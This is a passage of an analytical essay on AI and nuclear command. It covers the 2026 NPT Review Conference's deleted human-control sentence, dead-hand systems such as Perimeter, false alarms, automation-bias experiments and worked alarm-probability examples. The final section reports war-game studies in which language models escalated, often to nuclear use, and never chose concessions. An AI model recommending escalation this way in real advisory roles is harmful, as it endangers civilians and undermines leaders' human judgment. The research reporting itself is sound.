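Russia's objection that the sentence was "unnecessary" is odd, because the sentence matched Russia's own account of its practice. If people already have decisive control over Russian nuclear weapons, Russia could have accepted the sentence without changing anything, and Viet had offered to welcome such statements. Russia's real concern may have been, as in 2025, how other governments would interpret "human control" in a shared text.

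Russia also had a general argument against separate steps to reduce nuclear risk. The head of its delegation, Belousov (2026), told the disarmament committee on 5 May that no model for reducing nuclear danger could work until governments dealt with the root causes of their conflicts. He did not mention AI, and he spoke the day before the zero draft appeared, so he was not responding to the sentence. The argument also applies poorly to human control. Russia doesn't need better relations with the West to keep a person in charge of launching its missiles, even if it might reasonably refuse to cut them while relations are so bad.

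There is fairly good evidence that only Russia objected to the sentence in the open debates. Neither Sethi and Samudra nor Rauf names another objector, and the Arms Control Association listed other governments' complaints in detail but reported none about this sentence. The three Western powers would have found it hard to object in public because the wording came partly from their own promise.

But governments settled the text of Rev. 3 in private, and the claim is much harder to support for that draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft, but these were commitments to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons. They do not say that the five worked together against human control. Still, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had voted with Russia against resolution 80/23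 in committee seven months earlier, so they may not have minded losing the sentence.

Under the consensus rule, other governments did not have to reveal whether they also opposed the sentence. One firm objection was enough to persuade a president seeking agreement to remove a sentence, so any other government that disliked it could stay quiet and let Russia take the blame. Russia is the only state known to have objected, but nobody outside the room can know whether it was the only one opposed.

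Sethi and Samudra argue that the refusal of even a softer text by all the nuclear-armed states, months after Mexico's resolution, "signals" that these states intend to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations". This is possible, since a government that expects to negotiate with its rivals might prefer to trade a promise on human control for something it wants, such as limits on missile defence, rather than give it away at a conference.

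However, they don't cite any government that proposed such an exchange, and the only objection they report came from Russia. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had also already given away much of the bargaining chip's value in earlier statements. Russia's worry about interpretation and Viet's need for a much shorter text explain the deletion at least as well, without assuming a hidden plan.

### Why the conference failed

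By the last morning, only one paragraph was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. It dealt with the IAEA's inspection of nuclear programmes and included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Viet had been trying to balance the two sides of this dispute since the zero draft, where he expressed concern over the IAEA Board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement and noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States opposed the passage on the attacks, and Viet replaced it in Rev. 1 with a general paragraph that named no country. Iran complained about the change and said it could not accept a document that named Iran when raising concerns about its nuclear programme. Rev. 3 added the harsher statement that Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon.

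Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. Viet consulted governments through Friday afternoon and returned to the General Assembly hall at about five o'clock.

Viet could have put the draft to the conference for a decision. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to block it publicly. Viet instead announced that the conference could not reach agreement. He told reporters afterwards that no one had blocked consensus, because there had been none to block, and that he had wanted to maintain his "neutrality".

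Governments still blamed each other. The American delegate said his country had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft, and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. Iran's delegate condemned the attacks on his country and accused the Western nuclear powers of violating the Treaty by keeping their arsenals. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the text forward, and Rauf quotes Russia as calling the text "a serious compromise reflecting a delicate and well-calibrated balance".

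Viet called the line on Iran a very important reason for the impasse, but acknowledged that governments also disagreed over other parts of the draft. On the last night he had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. The cuts upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Mexico protested that the text now referred to the humanitarian consequences of "nuclear war", where earlier drafts had referred to those of any use of nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) also treats the dispute between the United States and Iran as only part of the explanation. Elbahtimy noticed that many of the Treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the weakened draft passed.

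Nobody reports that AI or human control caused trouble on the last day, and the sentence had been gone since Thursday. Removing it was not enough to get the document adopted, and the dispute over Iran would have remained even if Viet had kept it. Russia might then have become a second obstacle, but that is a guess, because he never asked the conference to decide on a text that contained the sentence.

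When the conference failed, supporters of human control lost a chance to question the nuclear-weapon states about their policies. Rev. 3 would have required each of these states to discuss its national report with the other parties, who could have sent questions in advance. Another government could have asked Russia what it meant by "decisive human involvement", or asked the United States whether it still stood by its 2022 promise. Viet weakened this plan in the last draft by moving the discussions into private meetings and limiting them to the next review cycle, but governments could still have asked their questions. After Viet announced the failure, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and the conference did not adopt it.

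### Reactions

Guterres expressed his disappointment the same day in a United Nations statement, *Secretary-General Disappointed at Lack of Consensus at Nuclear Non-proliferation Conference*. He regretted that governments had missed a critical opportunity to make the world safer, thanked Viet, and appealed to all states to use dialogue and negotiation to lower nuclear risks. He did not mention AI or the human control he had asked the delegates for less than four weeks before. The statement was short and addressed the failure of the whole conference, so the omission is hardly a sign that he had changed his mind.

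Nakamitsu reminded reporters that the parties' legal obligations remained in force and said that three failures in a row should be taken "very seriously". *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that Viet called the result disastrous for the Treaty, but later told an Arms Control Association meeting that the failure was "not surprising". His two statements are compatible, since most observers had expected little from the conference.

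Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, called the final text "very modest" and blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for removing specific and time-bound commitments to disarm, but still considered the failure to adopt it a missed opportunity to strengthen the Treaty. Elbahtimy argued that the Treaty depends on governments' continued political support, which each such failure weakens, and rejected the claim that it works perfectly well without agreed documents. For human control, the loss of the document itself was small, because all that remained on the subject was a suggestion to discuss emerging technologies.

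In October, Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had "failed to address" the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. That is a fair description of the result, but it understates what happened during the negotiations, when a call for human control stayed in the draft for about two weeks and drew only one known objection. Nakamitsu's forecast was also half right, because governments took up the subject but removed it before the conference ended.

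The discussion continued at UN talks in Geneva on military AI. Arms Control Today (2026) reported in July that many participants there said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, although most of the discussion was about conventional warfare. The NPT's parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next Review Conference in 2031.

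## Whether a machine should ever be able to order retaliation

Russia called the sentence on human control unnecessary, but did not call it wrong. A few strategists think such a rule could be wrong in one situation, when a nuclear attack has killed the people authorized to order a response. They argue that an enemy would be less likely to attack if a machine could retaliate without those people.

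### The case for a dead hand

Suppose an enemy believes a surprise strike would kill the president and cut the links to the missile forces before anyone could give an order. The missiles might survive, but nobody would be left to order their launch, so in a bad enough crisis the enemy might be tempted to strike first. If it knew retaliation would follow whether or not the president survived, it would gain nothing by killing the president, and the temptation would disappear.

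The same machine might also make the defending country more cautious. A president who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to fire before the incoming missiles land, based on satellite and radar reports that may be wrong. Trusting an automatic system to retaliate would let the president wait to see whether anything explodes. Supporters of human control have to take this point seriously, because they also want to prevent an accidental war.

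The best-known proposal is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. They worried mainly about the time available to respond to an attack. According to an engineer they quote, a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, compared with about half an hour for a missile from Russian territory. They suggested that the president might have to choose responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and direct the launch.

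As Lowther and McGiffin describe it, their system would act on warning, choosing the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. For that reason, they wrote, it would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch". Despite the title, it isn't really a dead hand, which waits until bombs have exploded and the leaders have gone silent. A true dead hand is supposed to make acting on warning unnecessary, so the argument that automation lets a president wait doesn't support their proposal.

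Lowther and McGiffin also offered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close enough to its rivals to shorten their warning time too, in the hope of pushing them into arms control. They said their primary concern was not which path the country took. They also admitted that AI cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way it learned the board game Go.

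After the original article met a hostile reception, Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and his co-author had chosen a provocative title to attract readers and that AI was only one of four options, though he did not withdraw it. He complained that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes through stress and groupthink, and said any AI would need the same layers of safeguards that have contained human error. His point about standards is fair, but many of those layers are people who can refuse, and each layer uses up some of the time that automation is meant to save. The two men returned to the subject in March 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", published in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had carried the original article.

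In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the premise that warning time is collapsing. He wrote that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle gives leaders more time than an ordinary ballistic missile because it is slower over a long route. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but that has been true for decades. The danger may still be serious, though O'Brien also listed cheaper ways to deal with it, including mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

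He also suggested sending submarines to sea with a letter of last resort. British prime ministers write such letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Because the crews are at sea, an enemy can't remove the threat of retaliation by destroying the capital. This provides most of what a dead hand offers, but a person rather than a machine decides whether to fire.

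### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building a dead hand, with a system called Perimeter. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes the procedure for using it. When early-warning sensors detected an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which allowed the network to transmit a launch order later but did not itself launch anything. Reserve command posts then waited for the launch order. If they lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves.

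Perimeter is one of several ways to send that order. Rockets carrying radio equipment instead of warheads fly over the country and broadcast the order, and the surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews. The United States once had rockets for a similar purpose, but someone had to actively decide to use them, according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

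There is good evidence that people also made the decision in the Soviet system. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it, said that officers in a protected bunker kept the final say, according to the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) dates the system's entry into service to January 1985. In an internal document from 1985, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official for the defence industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), published the passage. Belyakov would probably not have complained that the proposal was neglected if a fully automated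 system were already running.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes interviews by a Pentagon contractor in which Soviet veterans remembered it differently. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored using sensors that reacted to light, shock or radiation to launch the command rockets, but stopped because they judged such systems "too dangerous and unreliable". Several others said the military did deploy an automatic trigger, for use only in a crisis. Belyakov's document deserves more weight than these recollections because he wrote it at the time, but it cannot show what happened after 1985.

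The question came up again in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military had bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, and more than 600 kilometres of cable, for a command bunker in the Urals. Podvig replied that Russia had never switched the system off, so it could not have reactivated it. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who had worked on the upgrade, had written that the system could now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In automated mode an officer makes the final decision, whereas in automatic mode the leadership switches the system on beforehand and it launches without a new decision once it detects the right conditions.

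Podvig says the automatic option already existed in the 1980s, but he knows of no document showing that the Soviet system ever ran that way. Khalin described what the equipment can do, which is weak evidence of how Russia uses it. Podvig also doubts that it matters much in the bunker whether the system is in automatic mode, because an officer there may simply turn a key when a red light comes on. But he gives a counterexample in which the Soviet missile command sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

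### Accidents, second thoughts and sabotage

The most obvious objection is that the machine might fire by mistake. RAND treats Russia's dead hand falsely detecting an attack as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. Perimeter offers some protection by requiring several conditions to be met together, but one event could meet more than one of them. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, for example, might set off the blast sensors and cut the leadership's communications. The preliminary command would then be the only safeguard left, and in a crisis the leaders might already have given it.

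A system that acts on warning, like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed, would have a harder task. O'Brien notes that a computer playing Go always knows where the pieces are, whereas in a war the enemy feeds false data to the sensors and destroys the networks that carry their reports. Designers could make the system ignore doubtful signals, but it would then be more likely to miss a real attack.

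Another objection is that automation takes away the chance to stop a war. The threat of retaliation is useful before an attack, but once the bombs have fallen, firing back cannot save the dead and may bring a second attack on the survivors. The remaining leaders might discover that the attack was an accident, or decide to negotiate after losing one city. They could stop a machine from retaliating only if its designers had provided an override, and the machine is built for a situation in which there may be nobody left to use one.

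Hill and Gerras, writing for the US Army War College, reverse this objection by asking whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader assisted by AI. Perhaps it could, but it would need only the power to object to a launch, not to order one. It would also make a poor dead hand, because an enemy that expected mercy would be less afraid to attack.

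A hostile government might try to disable the machine, and a third party might try to trigger it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack. The games did not test an automatic launcher, but they suggest that believing the other side's system is vulnerable can encourage an attack.

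An adversary must also know about the machine to be deterred by it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Yarynich thought this was "utter stupidity", West Hawaii Today (2012) reported. Announcing the system would only partly solve the problem, because a government cannot easily prove that it has switched the machine on without revealing details that would help an enemy attack it. If a rival suspects a bluff, the machine will not deter it but could still cause an accident. The rival might instead believe the announcement but distrust the software, and want to destroy the machine before it malfunctions.

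It is also uncertain whether a dead hand would make leaders more patient. Podvig writes that from the early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter entered service, Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. So Perimeter supported this policy but did not create it. American submarines already make retaliation very likely, yet successive administrations have kept the option of a prompt launch despite decades of criticism, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019).

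### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested whether people find an automated nuclear threat more convincing than one a leader would carry out himself. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO disobeyed. In one version of the explicit threat Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would fire automatically.

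Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public, in September 2023 and February 2024, and on 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Members of the public read only one version of the explicit threat, while the MPs read both in random order. The text in the first experiment said outright that a computer would make the final decision, but the researchers removed that line from the later experiments to make the test harder.

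| Participants | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO disobeyed | Willingness to disobey | Belief that Russia would fire by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed disobeying, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer supported disobeying | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

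Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to give in without making them think a launch was much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have thought an automatic launcher would give them a better excuse to back down.

These experiments only weakly support the case for a dead hand. Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, whereas a dead hand is meant to deter a nuclear attack on its owner, and most people already find a threat to retaliate for such an attack believable. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, so the experiments left out the doubt a real adversary would have. The experiments do reveal a separate danger, that an aggressor could use automation for blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that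 they are not recommending such systems.

### A break-even illustration

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack is 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 in 1,000, and automation would deter a fifth of such attacks. It then prevents 0.02 per cent a year:

0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

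Automation lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if the machine's own chance of firing wrongly is below 1 in 5,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, automation starts five wars for every one it prevents.

The calculation so far leaves out the benefit of a more patient president. Suppose there is also a 0.05 per cent chance each year that a president launches on a false warning, and that trust in the machine halves that chance. This lowers the annual risk by another 0.025 percentage points, so the machine could fire wrongly up to about once in 2,200 years without doing more harm than good. But this benefit depends on the government giving up launch on warning. And if the machine frightens a rival into striking early, the share of attacks it deters could be zero or negative, in which case no level of reliability would be good enough.

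Nobody can measure these inputs. No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a surprise nuclear attack, so there is no record from which to calculate their frequency, and nobody can count the attacks that a machine would have deterred. Experience cannot establish the error rate either, because engineers would need about 15,000 years without a wrongful launch to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 5,000 a year. Forty years without one would rule out only rates above roughly 7 per cent a year. Simulations can run much faster, but they include only the failures that their designers thought of.

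Neither Lowther and McGiffin nor their critics can prove whether a dead hand would make the world safer. That uncertainty favours the critics, because a government that builds one adds a new way for a war to start in return for a benefit it can't demonstrate. Alternatives such as submarines and mobile command posts also protect its ability to retaliate without this risk.

### What governments say in public

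No government now publicly defends giving a machine full authority to launch nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law comes closest, but the "automatic" strike it provides for may refer to officers following a plan. Russia told the Review Conference that it ensures decisive human involvement, though its government newspaper still describes Perimeter as an automatic system built for deterrence (Yesina, *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, 2026). Khalin wrote as a retired officer in a veterans' newspaper, and Lowther said his views were not those of the US government.

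Schwartz and Horowitz report that even among scholars, very few advocate automating the launch, and that nearly all of those who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision. A dead hand can deter only those who know about it, so a government that wanted one would have a reason to say so. Public silence is therefore some evidence that no government relies on one, but not proof, because the Soviet Union kept even Perimeter secret.

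## Whether a human at the last step is enough

Hardly anyone wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons, so the practical dispute is about what happens before a person decides. Most of the nuclear-armed states' pledges reserve the final decision for a human. Critics argue that a president who sees only what software has selected, summarised and ranked makes that decision in name only.

### The two sides

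In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned that leaders who relied on an AI adviser might carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would effectively put the software in charge. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's systems are dangerous enough, because they could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation, or overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

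In his July 2026 remarks for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball said that speed could endanger human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them. Planners draw up those plans long before a crisis. If software picked the targets and the planners barely checked them, a president with a few minutes to choose among their options would be unlikely to notice.

Defenders of AI decision support agree that a person must decide. Peters (2026) says in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons, but thinks AI could help people understand how a crisis might escalate. Presidents have always seen filtered information, because officers choose what goes into a briefing, and those officers may be tired, frightened or wrong. So the fair comparison is between advice that software helped to prepare and advice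 that people prepared alone.

The defenders' best argument is that better software could reduce false alarms and buy time. Some supporters of human control accept part of it. Braulio Fausto is a diplomat from Mexico, which drafted resolution 80/23. He told a forum in November 2026 that AI might identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave people less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

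Whether AI gives people more time or less depends largely on what they use it for. Software that assesses a missile warning faster leaves the president more time to decide, because the missile takes as long to arrive as before. Targeting has no fixed deadline, so commanders can use the time they save to strike faster. That seems to have happened in the 2026 war against Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that an American system called Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes, when it used to take hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

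People can trust a machine too little or too much, and both mistakes have contributed to deaths in air defence. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries failed in two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame those deaths partly on an established practice of leaving the batteries on their automated settings. A rule that only requires a human to decide doesn't prevent either mistake.

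### What is known about present use

In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", according to the Arms Control Association. Decision advantage means understanding a situation and acting on it faster than an opponent. He also saw potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more closely.

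His successor, who in March 2026 called AI integral to the mission of US Strategic Command, said it was for "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". Interpretation should interest the critics because the program's output already contains a judgment by the time anyone reads it, whereas a program that only stores or sorts satellite data leaves the judgment to an analyst.

Neither commander said which data the software handles or whether its output would reach the president during an attack. Strategic Command also plans, trains and maintains its forces, and a separate command, NORAD, is mainly responsible for confirming a missile attack on North America. The two statements are good evidence that American nuclear forces use AI widely, but weak evidence that AI already shapes what a president would hear.

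Public evidence about other countries is thinner and mostly concerns conventional war. Kahn and colleagues report that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with decision-support tools to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it. They also describe Israel's use of two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. None of this shows that these countries use similar tools in nuclear command. However, a tool bought for conventional war could still influence a nuclear decision, for example if its output led leaders to believe that an enemy was moving its missiles.

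### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, realistic data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles, found nothing, and concluded after about six minutes that there was no attack.

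On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any sensible pattern, screens at different headquarters didn't match, and the sensors had detected no launch. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was the cause. The equipment constantly tested the lines between headquarters by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip put twos where there should have been zeros. The same thing happened three days later.

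The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the error came from the satellite system itself. It reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although missiles would not yet have been within their range. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said he had never been certain and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

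In all three cases, officers rejected the alarm using evidence or knowledge from outside the part of the system that had failed. The Americans could check separate sensors. Petrov had little more than his understanding of how a nuclear war would begin, which a program trained on simulated attacks might have lacked.

These cases are the strongest evidence that a human at the last step is not enough. The people involved worked at the warning stage and stopped the alarm before a president or general secretary had to decide anything. A pledge that protects only the final decision would have allowed a government to replace all of them with software.

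The same cases also give defenders of automation some support. Better engineering could have prevented all three false alarms, and the Americans responded to theirs by moving tests to a separate site and adding checks for corrupted messages. A modern program might recognise sunlit clouds more reliably than Petrov's satellites did. Three successes also don't prove that people are good at catching errors, because a missed one might have led to a nuclear war that left no historians to record it. Petrov gave himself only even odds of being right, and another officer might have passed on the warning.

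### Experiments on trust in machines

Petrov resisted automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn tested how common this bias is among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Each participant had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

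After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer on its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

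Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answer on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. This is worrying for nuclear warning because nobody has had practice at recognising a real nuclear attack.

These figures include every change of answer, even when the AI was right and the person had been wrong. They measure how much people rely on AI, which is only loosely related to how often it misleads them.

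Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, while the comparison group did so in 9 per cent.

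Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets who volunteered may also have been unusually careful.

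The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as distrust of algorithms. This figure is probably far too high, because they seem to have counted people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. Their totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice.

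The cadets' results are encouraging for anyone who thinks training can make human control work, but a mistake rate of 8 per cent would still be alarming at a warning centre. The experiment also left out an important kind of error, in which a person misses a threat because the software did not flag it. Participants always gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but an officer who relies on software to flag missiles may never look at the data it did not flag.

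The experiment also made the advice easy to distrust, since it was often wrong. A nuclear warning system correctly reports no attack almost every day, which gives its users few reasons to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

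### A worked example: how often an alarm is real

The following numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and produces a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. That false alarm rate would be far lower than the American one in 1979 and 1980, when there were three serious false alarms in seven months.

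Real alarms per day: 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099

False alarms per day: 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001

Share of alarms that are real: 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

The system catches 99 per cent of attacks, but 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Attacks are so rare that even very infrequent faults cause many more alarms.

Now suppose new software cuts false alarms tenfold, to one every 100,000 days. The share of alarms that are real rises to about 9 per cent. That improvement supports the case for better software, but an officer who sees an alarm should still think it is probably false.

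Whether the new software makes a mistaken launch less likely depends on how much people trust it. If officers and leaders believed 2 per cent of the old system's false alarms, they would believe one about once in 1,370 years. If the new software gave a tenth as many false alarms, but people trusted it enough to believe 30 per cent of them, they would believe one about once in 910 years. The software would reduce the danger only if people believed less than 20 per cent of its false alarms.

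Nobody has measured these percentages for nuclear warning, and a jump from 2 to 30 per cent may be too pessimistic. But there is reason to expect a large increase. Some officers would see the system fail during their careers if false alarms came every 27 years, but if they came every 270 years, probably no one on duty would have seen it fail or worked with anyone who had.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which is much higher in a crisis.

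| Daily chance of attack | One false alarm every | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 days | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 days | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 days | 91% |

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded, so the same alarm should lead to different conclusions on a quiet day and during a war. Someone has to estimate that earlier likelihood. A program that reports a "91 per cent" chance of attack therefore depends on a human guess, and a president ought to know what that guess was.

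A separate check can help more than better software. On the quiet day, with the original system, 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a different kind of sensor would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms, its confirmation would raise the chance that the attack is real from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Without confirmation, the alarm would almost certainly be false. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. If one program processes the data from both, a single fault could produce the alarm and its confirmation.

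### Crises played by language models

Presidents hear proposed responses from their advisers as well as warnings, and researchers have begun to test what large language models would propose. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study, using five models that are now long out of date. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

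Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with one small model. In ten games with the standard instructions, the countries took about six nuclear actions in total. When the researchers told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and the countries took no nuclear actions.

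Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is useful, but if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more peaceful, a careless sentence might make it more aggressive, and a staff officer in a hurry might not notice the difference.

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London, reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 per cent of games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in the field. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland.

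Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the game's random accidents escalated that choice to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the game's eight kinds of concession, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

Payne's rules explain some of this. The player who escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths were not part of any victory condition. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Deadlines had a particularly large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

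The choice of model matters as well as the design of the game. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. Other models escalated much further in the same scenario. A government that tested a model only in slow-moving crises could also get a misleadingly calm result.

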